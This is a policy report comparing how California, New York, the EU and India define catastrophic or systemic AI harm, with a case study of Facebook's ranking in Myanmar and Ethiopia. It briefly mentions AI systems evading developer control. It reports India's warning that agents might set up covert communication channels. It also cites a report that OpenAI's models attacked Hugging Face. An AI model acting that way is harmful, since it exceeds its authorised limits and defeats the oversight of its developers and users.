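# Non-Western Perspectives on Catastrophic AI Harm in International Governance

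## What Western AI rules count as catastrophic

Catastrophic AI harm is damage from artificial intelligence so large that ordinary regulation and recovery seem inadequate. The usual examples are an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, a cyberattack that takes down critical infrastructure, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term comes up mostly in discussions of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States or China, build these models.

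Since 2023, governments have written the idea of catastrophic AI harm into declarations, laws and codes, the best known of which come from the United States and Europe. Most people live elsewhere, and governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America have their own views of which AI harms are most serious. Many of them take part in the same international negotiations as the United States and the European Union. They hold no common position, so any single label for them is somewhat misleading.

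"Non-Western" covers India, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya, but also rich countries such as Japan, South Korea and Singapore. China is non-Western too, but it is a frontier AI power, and the states discussed here are those outside the United States, Europe and China. "Global South" is a narrower term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific as a political grouping, which does not include Japan. Researchers also use the term "Global Majority", which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) applies to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have a history of socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities others have racialised as minorities. A complaint made on behalf of the Global South may therefore not apply to Singapore, and a Singaporean policy is poor evidence of what Kenya wants.

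### Four choices in a definition

Anyone who defines catastrophe has to decide how much harm is enough, usually in deaths or money. They have to decide which causes count, since a law about weapons and a law about AI in general will cover different events even at the same death toll. They also have to decide whether the harm must come from one incident or can become severe through many smaller events with no single trigger. Finally, they have to decide whose harm counts, which might be anyone's in the world, one state's or market's, or a particular group's within a country.

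An event can qualify under one of these choices and fail under another. Suppose a chatbot gives bad medical advice in a language it handles poorly, and sixty people in different towns die as a result over a year. The case would meet a threshold of fifty deaths, but it would fall outside any definition that requires a single incident or that lists weapons and cyberattacks as the only causes. When someone objects that a definition "ignores" a harm, the remedy depends on which of the four choices excluded it.

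### The Bletchley Declaration

The common starting point is the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) refers to a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The signatories singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems might amplify disinformation. They set no threshold for catastrophic harm in deaths, money or time.

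The signatories also addressed everyday harms. In an earlier paragraph, they described fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human rights as critically important issues, but they used the word "catastrophic" only for frontier AI. They also allowed each country to classify risks according to its national circumstances, and a government with different concerns could reasonably rely on that clause.

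The declaration is only partly Western. The UK government's announcement (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and China. Signing is weak evidence that these governments shaped the wording, but they did accept it. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the second day, names only eleven governmental parties, of which Japan, South Korea and Singapore are the only non-Western ones. It does not include India, Brazil or the three African signatories.

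An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that mainly tests AI models and also studies their risks. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, is the one others cite most often. An institute need not be a regulator, so a country can have one without having an AI law. It can also have an AI law but nobody able to test a model. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of Europe's code for frontier models note that the British institute has no regulation to enforce, but they envy its success in hiring technical staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

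### California and New York

California's legislators put numbers on the idea. Their Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, obliges the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and obliges all frontier developers to report serious incidents. The full text, available as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) in an online archive of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model has to be doing one of three things:

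- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting, with no meaningful human oversight, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A case must meet all of these conditions. The chatbot that gave bad medical advice fails the conditions on single incidents and on cause. A model that gave expert help to someone who then released a pathogen in Lagos and killed sixty people would qualify, because the definition does not require the victims to be in California or even in the United States.

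The definition also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and lawful federal government activity. On its face, the last exclusion covers lawful American military use.

The Californian definition is more generous than one might expect about whose harm counts, but the rest of the law is less so. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The office or the state's attorney general may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority with jurisdiction within 24 hours, and that authority might conceivably be a foreign one. Unlike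 the deaths threshold, the billion-dollar threshold for property damage is harder to meet in poor cities. A billion dollars is a much larger share of the property in a poor city than in a rich one, so the same physical destruction may count in San Francisco but not in Dhaka.

The figure of 50 is not a scientific finding. In July 2025 an analysis by the California State Assembly described a draft with a threshold of more than 100 people, and by September the Assembly was analysing a version with 50. The law also schedules no review of the number. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk".

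Those other definitions determine whom the law binds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. In their findings, the legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and left those models to future legislation.

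New York now has nearly the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at the end of 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* identifies Senate Bill S8828 as the rewrite, and the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* treats that bill and its Assembly counterpart as a single amended Act. The New York State Assembly's version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's thresholds of fifty people and a billion dollars, its single-incident requirement and its three causes almost word for word. Another alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, confirms that the computing and revenue thresholds also match and that the law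 takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York and California laws differ in procedure. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's reports go to a new office in the state's financial regulator. That office may forward them at its discretion to "other governmental entities." The law does not limit these entities to a fixed list, but it is unclear whether state officials would read the phrase to include a foreign government such as Kenya's.

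### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not define catastrophe. Its nearest equivalent is "systemic risk", which the European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the businesses that build on a model and sell what they have built.

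The European text sets no minimum number of casualties or monetary loss. It does not require harm to come from a single incident, so cumulative harm can qualify. Damage to fundamental rights can also qualify, which a definition limited to injuries and property would exclude. The European text is broader than the Californian one on three of the four choices.

The EU definition is narrower on the fourth point. Read literally, it does not cover a harm that falls entirely outside Europe and leaves the Union market untouched, however bad the harm is. How much this matters in practice depends on the harm. If a company must check whether its model can help build a biological weapon, any safeguard it then adds may protect people in Jakarta as well as in Paris. The Union-market condition probably matters more for local harms, such as a model that fails dangerously in a language few Europeans speak,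 because EU rules do not require companies selling into Europe to look for such failures.

The EU AI Act gives examples in its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles. *Recital 110* lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also lists harmful bias, disinformation, and a chain reaction whose damage might reach a whole city, field of activity or community. That last example is about the closest European law comes to describing an AI catastrophe, though the community could be quite small.

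Companies needed something more concrete, and they got it in July 2025 with the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary. A company that signs it has a recognised way of meeting its duties under the Act, and the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the duties on systemic risk. The European Commission's text of that chapter names four systemic risks:

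- enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers.

Beyond these four, the company compiles its own list of risks, drawing on five types (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and on many examples, including discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, concentration of power and hateful or radicalising content. Impact on the Union market is an "essential characteristic" of a systemic risk, while speed, cascading effects and difficulty of reversal are contributing factors. The company also sets its own risk tiers and criteria for what is acceptable, so it is the first to decide how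 much harm is too much.

| Text | How much harm | From what cause | Over what time | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | "Serious, even catastrophic"; no figure | Misuse of the most capable models, or problems in controlling them | Not specified | Not specified |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property | Weapons assistance; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | A single incident | Anyone; the definition has no territorial limit |
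| New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Same as California | Same as California | A single incident | Same as California |
| EU AI Act (2024) | "Significant impact"; no figure | Capabilities specific to the most advanced general-purpose models | No single-incident condition | The Union market |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Tiers that each company sets | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies | No single-incident condition; speed and irreversibility add weight | The Union market |

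### A wider scientific list

Scientists have taken a broader view of AI risks than legislators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review with contributors from many countries, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use covers AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions cover reliability problems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on labour markets and human autonomy.

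In the scientific report, "systemic" risks are risks to society or the economy as a whole. The EU's AI Act defines the term differently. Job losses are a systemic risk by the report's definition, but under the Act they would also have to be specific to the most advanced models and affect the EU market. The report is not a statute and sets no threshold, and a chapter on a risk does not mean the risk was found to be catastrophic. However, it does include two risks that the American definitions do not cover, unreliable systems and disrupted labour markets.

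An internationally written report can still change which risks it lists from one edition to the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed bias among the main malfunctions and described concrete harms from it, but bias no longer has its own heading in the 2026 edition's table of contents.

### The charge of omission and the reply

Critics say that definitions like these leave out harms that matter elsewhere. Okolo and Raji argue more generally that because computing power, data and expertise are concentrated in the West and China, the countries that build AI also write the rules for it, and those rules often sideline everyone else's priorities. The United States alone has almost half the world's data centres, while 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67 percent worldwide. Part of their objection is about who takes part in writing the rules, and that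 part would stand even if the resulting definitions were good.

Speakers on five regions made different complaints in *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the transcript of a webinar that the Brookings Institution held in Washington. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori graduate student in Australia, talked about data centres that consume water and power while the Pacific islands face rising seas, and accused the AI safety movement of chasing undefined futures and ignoring present damage. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies named the lack of Creole and Indigenous languages in training data, dependence on foreign systems, and automation of the tourism and call-centre jobs that Caribbean economies rely on. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said the debate in Latin America is about bias, fairness, transparency and privacy, and that "AI safety" may not even have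 a perfect translation into Spanish.

Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, speaking on Southeast Asia, shared the Western concern about offensive cyber capabilities but objected that companies test for them without people who know how crime works in the region. Scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia already employ hundreds of thousands of operators and, by the estimate he cited, cost Americans alone billions of dollars a year. If criminals used frontier models to multiply those scams, the losses could easily pass a billion dollars and still not count as catastrophic under California's rules, because they would come from many small frauds directed by people.

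The five speakers are individuals, not governments, and Okolo moderated the event, so it is hardly independent of her chapter. Still, they show that there are several kinds of objection. The harms to water and jobs fall outside the American definitions because of their causes and timing. The EU's Union-market condition is an obstacle to counting the missing languages. Kraprayoon could keep the Western list of causes and change who does the testing.

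European and American campaigners made the same complaint while the EU's Code was in draft. A joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) objected that the third draft let companies choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights. Outside assessors would then look only at the risks a company had chosen, and the company could decline to tell businesses building on its model about the rest. A month later, the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025) argued that leaving these risks off the main list could mislead companies about what their models might do and what the Act requires of them.

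The draft listed fundamental rights in an appendix, as something for companies to consider. The final Code includes them among its five types of risk, but it describes only one of its four named risks, manipulation, as something that could undermine them.

Defenders of the narrow definitions answer that they are narrow on purpose, because other laws deal with the other harms. Goodwin's alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as aimed at catastrophic risk rather than at more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation or privacy. California did not neglect those problems. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that the state enacted more than a dozen AI laws in the same round. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* similarly describes RAISE as unusual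 among state AI laws because most of the others address bias, discrimination or consumer deception. In Europe, signatories of the Code recognise that other EU laws complement it. One of those, the Digital Services Act, already requires very large online platforms to assess their effects on fundamental rights and elections.

There is also a practical argument for this division of labour. Duties this heavy are easier to justify and enforce when they bind a few companies and concern a few dangers. If a definition of catastrophe covered every serious harm, a regulator with a small staff would have little guidance on where to look first.

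But the reply depends on those other laws existing. Californians can turn to state statutes when an algorithm treats them unfairly, and Europeans can turn to the Digital Services Act. These laws weren't written for people in Myanmar or Ethiopia, where critics link social media algorithms to violence that has already killed people. The narrow definition may reach those countries without the other laws that were supposed to accompany it.

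## Social media algorithms and mass violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began attacking villages of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. In November 2020, war broke out in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. During both conflicts, people used Facebook to call for violence against an ethnic group, and critics accuse the company, now called Meta, of spreading those calls through the software that ranks posts. That software is an older and narrower kind of AI than chatbots. If the critics are right, it may already have contributed to far more deaths than the fifty in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

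### How ranking can spread incitement

When someone opens Facebook, the software gathers posts that the person might see. Machine-learning models estimate how likely the person is to like each post, comment on it or share it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. In a simplified form:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + (weight of a share × chance of a share)

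To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an algorithm gives a post 1 point for a like, 10 for a comment and 20 for a share. A post about a closed road has a 10 percent chance of getting a like, 1 percent of a comment and 0.5 percent of a share, so its expected score is 0.3. A post accusing a named neighbour of working for the enemy has only a 4 percent chance of a like, but 5 percent of a comment and 4 percent of a share. Its expected score is 1.34, more than four times as high. Comments calling the accusation a lie also raise its score.

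The software then uses the first readers' reactions to update its estimates and shows the post to more people, including some who have never heard of the author. Authors notice which posts spread and write more like them. All of this can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

Amplification here means the extra audience a post gains from ranking, compared with a neutral order such as newest first. It differs from hosting a post or failing to remove it, although critics often object to all three together.

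Facebook's best-known measure of engagement was "Meaningful Social Interactions". In the opinion piece *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that the company preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts in Ethiopia because removals would have lowered this measure. Facebook adopted the measure in 2018, so it cannot explain the violence in Myanmar in 2017, though the company was already ranking posts by predicted engagement.

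### Why moderation was weak

Moderation is supposed to catch harmful posts that ranking algorithms spread. Software flags suspect posts, users report others, and human reviewers decide what to remove. Each of these steps works worse in Burmese, Amharic and Tigrinya than in English. Detection software learns from large numbers of labelled examples, and companies have far fewer of them in these languages. In 2017, most phones in Myanmar also used a local text encoding that software built for the international standard could not read properly. Amharic and Tigrinya share a script, but a reviewer who knows one does not necessarily understand the other.

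Recognizing incitement also requires local knowledge. A publication by Myanmar's army contains the line "Despite living among peacocks, crows cannot become peacocks." UN investigators cited it as an example of how the army treats the Rohingya as outsiders, but a reviewer couldn't tell from a literal translation that the line is about the Rohingya.

Moderators employed by the outsourcing firm Sama did much of the human review for Ethiopia from Nairobi. Nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, had urged social media companies to keep in regular contact with Ethiopian civil society and set up fast channels for reporting dangerous posts. Meta had a "trusted partner" programme for such reports, but Gathimba recounts that Ethiopian partners described a complacent response, and one recalled Facebook staff answering that they were not "arbiters of truth".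 Readers had few other sources to check rumours against, since Ethiopian media barely covered the areas where the fighting was.

### The evidence from Myanmar

Three investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council produced the fullest account of the killings. Myanmar's government never gave them access to the country. They relied on 875 in-depth interviews, satellite images, and authenticated documents and video. Their standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court's.

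The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths, from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, as conservative. Nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh by mid-August 2018. Attackers destroyed all or part of at least 392 villages, 40 percent of the settlements in northern Rakhine.

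They held Myanmar's army chiefly responsible. Commanders had flown in extra troops and armed local men from early August 2017, weeks before the Rohingya militant attacks that the commanders cited as their reason. Decades of official policy had left most Rohingya without citizenship or freedom of movement, and mass expulsions in the 1970s and 1990s took place before Facebook existed. A hate campaign before an earlier wave of violence in 2012 used publications, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops.

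In September 2017 the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, used Facebook to describe the "Bengali problem", his term for the Rohingya, as an "unfinished job". Euronews (2018) quoted UN investigators' judgement that "the role of social media is significant" and reported their finding that people were still inciting hatred against the Rohingya on Facebook. In March 2018 the investigators had called the role "determining", according to TIME's *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a 'Determining' Role in Violence*, and that stronger word is better known than the "significant" of their final report.

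The investigators also left open how far Facebook posts had led to violence and discrimination offline. Amnesty International quotes their recommendation that this be examined "independently and thoroughly".

Facebook commissioned its own assessment in 2018 from BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy. The main conclusion, which Facebook accepted, was that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. In a commentary, *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, BSR praised Facebook for publishing the assessment unredacted. Facebook's admission matters because it was against the company's interest, but it concerns inaction and does not measure amplification. According to Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018), Facebook also admitted on the day the UN investigators reported that it had been "too slow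 to act" and claimed to have better technology for finding hate speech.

A second UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, collects evidence for prosecutions and later examined the army's part in the online campaign. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) covers material from July to December 2017 on 43 Facebook pages. Meta had removed all of these pages, but only in August 2018, a year after the killings began. This kind of study can show who spread hatred and when, but it cannot easily show how much the ranking algorithm added to its reach, because an army with popular pages can reach a large audience without one.

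Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes the strongest accusation against the algorithms themselves. It concludes that Meta's systems "proactively amplified" content inciting violence, and that this substantially increased the risk of mass violence. In announcing the report, Amnesty added that the company "knew or should have known" what its systems were doing. Even so, Amnesty claims only that the algorithms raised the risk of violence and contributed to it, and describes them as adding fuel to existing discrimination.

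There is good evidence that incitement was widespread on Facebook and that the company responded late. Engagement ranking probably amplified the incitement, but how much is much less certain. Meta is best placed to measure this because it holds the records of how each post reached each user. None of these investigations estimated how many people would have lived if Facebook had ranked posts differently. Ranking may have made civilians more willing to join in the violence or approve of it, and some Rakhine men did loot, burn and kill alongside the soldiers. But the UN investigators thought the army had orchestrated their involvement, and the army may have been able to carry out a planned operation without viral posts.

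### Ethiopia and the case in Kenya

In Ethiopia, the link between specific posts and a killing is easier to trace. In October 2021 a viral Facebook post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, as Tigrayan and claimed he had ties to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was fighting the government. Users called him a "snake". Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead.

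His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. His co-petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty in Kenya, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional law organisation. Tekle says that Facebook posts falsely linked him to the same party and that he can't safely go home. The petitioners allege that Facebook's algorithm recommended incitement, that its moderators failed to remove it, and that Meta protects users in Africa less well than users elsewhere. Amnesty is an interested party in the case, so it is not a neutral source on it.

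The sequence of events before the professor's death suggests that Facebook contributed to it, but does not prove that ranking, rather than ordinary sharing, carried the posts to the killers, or that they would not have acted otherwise. This evidence also concerns only one death. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya court rules it can hear case against Meta* puts the toll of the whole war at "hundreds of thousands", without citing a source. Facebook cannot be responsible for all of those deaths, and nobody has estimated what share it is responsible for.

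Meta's defence so far has mostly been about where anyone may sue it. Its lawyers argued that:

- Meta is a Delaware company with no employees or infrastructure in Kenya, and its contractor there stopped moderating in March 2023;
- the events took place in Ethiopia, where the Kenyan constitution does not apply;
- a Kenyan court has no practical way to change Facebook's algorithm;
- Facebook's terms of service send disputes to courts in California.

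Outside court, Meta maintains that it invests heavily in moderation and works with partners who know the local languages and politics.

In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Justice L. N. Mugambi of the High Court of Kenya refused to strike out the petition. He reasoned that moderators in Nairobi might have affected human rights beyond Kenya, and that a Kenyan court could consider this. He referred the case to the Chief Justice, who must assign at least three judges. Mugambi thought several questions were weighty enough for them, including whether Meta's AI intentionally discriminates between regions. But a Kenyan judge may strike out a petition at this stage only if it is plainly hopeless, and Mugambi did not decide whether the algorithm had amplified anything.

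After the ruling, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that Meta would probably try to appeal. In November 2026, the parties were still arguing over whether the petitioners could add new evidence. According to Gathimba, the court was to hear Meta's objections on 12 November. Mereja Media's *Meta returns to Kenya's High Court on Thursday* notes that the court had not decided the allegations nearly four years after the filing. Gathimba also reports that the truce in Tigray has collapsed, so the same risks may be returning before the case is decided.

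### Would these events count as catastrophic?

The table goes through the conditions of California's SB 53 and the EU's definition of systemic risk one by one, on the assumption that everything the critics allege is true and that these rules had been in force at the time.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Yes, if ranking materially contributed to that many | Thousands died in Myanmar alone |
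| California: or more than $1 billion in property damage | Probably not in Rakhine | The buildings were cheap |
| California: a frontier model | No | Ranking software is not a general-purpose model |
| California: one of three listed causes | No | Incitement is not on the list |
| California: a single incident | Doubtful | One massacre might qualify, but the posts built up over time |
| EU: effects on safety, fundamental rights or society | Yes | No minimum number of victims |
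| EU: specific to the most capable general-purpose models | No | Same reason as in California |
| EU: significant impact on the Union market | Probably not | The harm fell in Asia and Africa |
| EU: a single incident | Not required | Cumulative harm can count |

California's SB 53 would exclude both Myanmar and Ethiopia on the type of model alone. The law also covers only models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and nobody had trained one that large in 2017. A defender of the law could fairly say that these exclusions prove little, since legislators wrote it for a different technology.

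If an army used a current frontier model to write thousands of posts against a minority in good Burmese, and its soldiers then killed several hundred people in one village, the case would involve the right type of model and look much more like a single incident. California's definition would most likely still exclude it, because the model gave no help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, it did not escape anyone's control, and officers directed it throughout. The campaign would resemble "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks named in the European Code of Practice, but its effect on the Union market would be hard to show because all the victims and nearly all the readers would be in Myanmar.

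The list of causes therefore matters more than the age of the technology. California's legislators covered what a model does with little human supervision and the help it provides with a few kinds of weapons, but not the help it provides to people who kill with rifles.

### Harm that builds up

More generally, the single-incident condition is hard to apply to cumulative harms such as incitement. A hundred thousand posts over three years can persuade people that their neighbours are a threat, even though any one post may do almost nothing. A company that waits for an "incident" before reporting will probably not report until the killing starts. It is also unclear when California's 15-day reporting period should begin.

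There is still a serious argument for requiring a single incident. Over a long enough period, almost any product used by billions of people will have played some small part in more than fifty deaths, through accidents, suicides or quarrels. If a law added up all these deaths, every large technology company would always count as causing a catastrophe, and the word would no longer help anyone set priorities. Requiring a single incident also keeps the causal chain short enough to check.

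Drug regulators can detect a harmful drug even when the deaths are scattered across many hospitals. They collect reports and check whether deaths are more common among people who take the drug than among similar people who don't. A platform could measure amplification fairly well in a similar way, by showing different rankings to different groups of users and comparing how much incitement each group sees. The effect on deaths would be much harder to measure, because users in both groups live in the same towns and talk to each other. A rule on cumulative harm would therefore work better if it limited measurable warning signs, such as the share of views of inciting posts that come from recommendations, or the time moderators take to answer a report in Tigrinya.

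Fixed sums of money have a different defect, because the same sum is a much larger share of a small economy than of a large one. In rounded World Bank figures for 2024, the GDP of the United States was about $29 trillion, Malawi's about $11 billion and Liberia's a little under $5 billion. One billion dollars is therefore about 0.003 percent of American GDP, 9 percent of Malawi's and 21 percent of Liberia's.

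GDP measures a year's output, not the value of buildings, so the comparison is only a rough guide to property damage. A more direct guide is the number of structures destroyed in Rakhine, which UN investigators put at 37,700 or more. For the damage to total $1 billion, those structures would have had to be worth about $26,500 each on average (this report's calculation). Most were village homes, in a state where the poverty rate is nearly double Myanmar's average, so an army can burn two-fifths of a region's settlements without reaching California's property damage threshold.

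Scaling the threshold to national income would not be a good solution. A billion dollars in the United States is the same share of GDP as roughly $165,000 in Liberia, so a single warehouse fire there would count as a catastrophe. Poor countries are better protected because harm has to meet only one of California's two thresholds, and the one for deaths and injuries counts a person in Monrovia the same as a person in San Francisco.

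### Platform law and human rights law

Many lawyers would say that frontier AI law is the wrong place to look for a remedy. In their detailed findings, which Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report* reproduces, the UN investigators recommended that all social media platforms in Myanmar base their moderation on international human rights law, including users' rights to free expression and privacy. They did not ask for a new category of catastrophic AI. Protecting users' rights matters because a government that can order a platform to remove "dangerous" posts can also order it to remove reports of a massacre, and Myanmar's rulers would have had a strong motive to do so.

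Platform law also addresses the fault more directly. The EU's Digital Services Act applies to very large platforms whatever model they use, so it covers even their small or specialised ranking algorithms. The petitioners in Nairobi also want remedies that SB 53's plans and incident reports would not provide. The Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* lists changes to the algorithm to demote incitement, starting with the emergency measures Facebook used after the US Capitol riot in January 2021, and enough moderators for East and Southern Africa. The petitioners also want a $2.4 billion restitution fund, as allAfrica's *Kenya* reports. A court can order such remedies under a constitution that protects life and dignity, without first deciding whether the harm was "catastrophic".

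This reply is largely right about the legal tools, and a small regulator would gain little from a definition of frontier risk that also covered every recommendation system. But these tools are of little use to people who cannot enforce them. The UN's principles on business and human rights do not by themselves bind companies, the Digital Services Act protects people in the EU, and Meta has spent much of the Kenyan case arguing that Kenya's constitution does not apply to it. The petitioners also cannot count on the Kenyan government, which wants outsourcing jobs from foreign technology companies and, in Gathimba's view, has in effect taken Meta's side.

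## India's AI guidelines and safety institute

The Nairobi case depends on what a court can do with a general constitution, whereas India's government has written its own account of which AI risks matter and who should deal with them. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published this account, the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, in November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, wrote it after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. The guidelines advise companies, ministries and regulators but are not legally binding.

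The committee adapted seven principles, or "sutras", from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. They are trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandability, and safety together with resilience and sustainability. Most could appear in any country's AI strategy, but "innovation over restraint" has more practical effect because it puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. The committee accordingly advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary.

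The reason is economic development. The committee expects wide use of AI to raise productivity, create jobs and bring services to people who speak Indian languages or cannot read well. If that is right, a rule that slows adoption also does harm that won't appear in incident reports.

### Six kinds of risk

The committee sorts the risks of AI into six categories:

- malicious use, such as deepfakes, poisoned training data and attacks on AI in critical infrastructure;
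- bias and discrimination, such as a hiring decision based on inaccurate data;
- transparency failures, such as training a system on personal data without consent;
- systemic risks, meaning disruption of the AI value chain by market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation;
- loss of control, which could disrupt public order and safety;
- national security, including disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons.

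The Indian list includes cyberattacks and loss of control, as the American and European lists do, but omits biological and chemical weapons, which are prominent on both. The committee also uses "systemic risk" in a sense found in neither the EU's AI Act nor the *International AI Safety Report*. The committee is mostly worried that India could lose its supply of AI.

The committee treats loss of control mainly as a problem for whoever operates a system. It recommends that people review or override the system's outputs at critical decision points. Where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading, it suggests circuit breakers and automatic limits. It also calls for regular testing, audit trails and reporting in critical sectors. In a passage on AI agents, it warns that advanced systems might set up covert ways of communicating and cause "disruptive loss of control".

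These precautions are sensible for a bank or a power company, but they would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control abroad before any Indian company has installed it. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* describes how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use worldwide, in July 2026.

On national security, the committee wants a national database of AI incidents to include classified intelligence about disinformation, cyberattacks and "hybrid threats". It also wants police and technical experts to use incident reports to protect telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants. Of the harms the document covers, an attack on such infrastructure is perhaps the closest to a catastrophe in the Californian sense.

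### No ranking and no threshold

The committee does not rank the six categories, but its wording suggests its priorities. It calls harmful deepfakes a "growing menace to society" and asks for immediate action on them, but not on loss of control. It singles out children, whom recommendation engines may harm, and women, who are the main targets of sexual deepfakes. It says regulators should prioritize "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being".

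A month later, a summary for parliament from the government's press office similarly gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of the risks (Press Information Bureau, 2025). California's law would not treat any of these as catastrophic.

The committee's chapter on risk sets no threshold, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, for when harm becomes a catastrophe. It does allow for cumulative harm, because it borrows a definition of an AI incident from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that covers a series of events as well as a single one. That definition also includes human rights violations, injuries and property damage. The committee's own glossary defines an incident more narrowly, as an event in which a system malfunctions, produces unintended outcomes or behaves unpredictably. A deepfake that works as its maker intended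 would count under the OECD's definition but arguably not under the glossary's.

A threshold may come later, as the committee wants India to develop its own framework for classifying risks, based on empirical evidence of harm in India, which the incident database is supposed to supply. This method suits frequent harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, better than rare and very large ones. India has no record of an engineered epidemic, and by the time the database recorded one, it would be too late to prevent it. The committee recommends foresight research and simulation exercises, which would help, but it does not explain how to weigh a simulated disaster against thousands of recorded frauds.

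### The case against a general AI law

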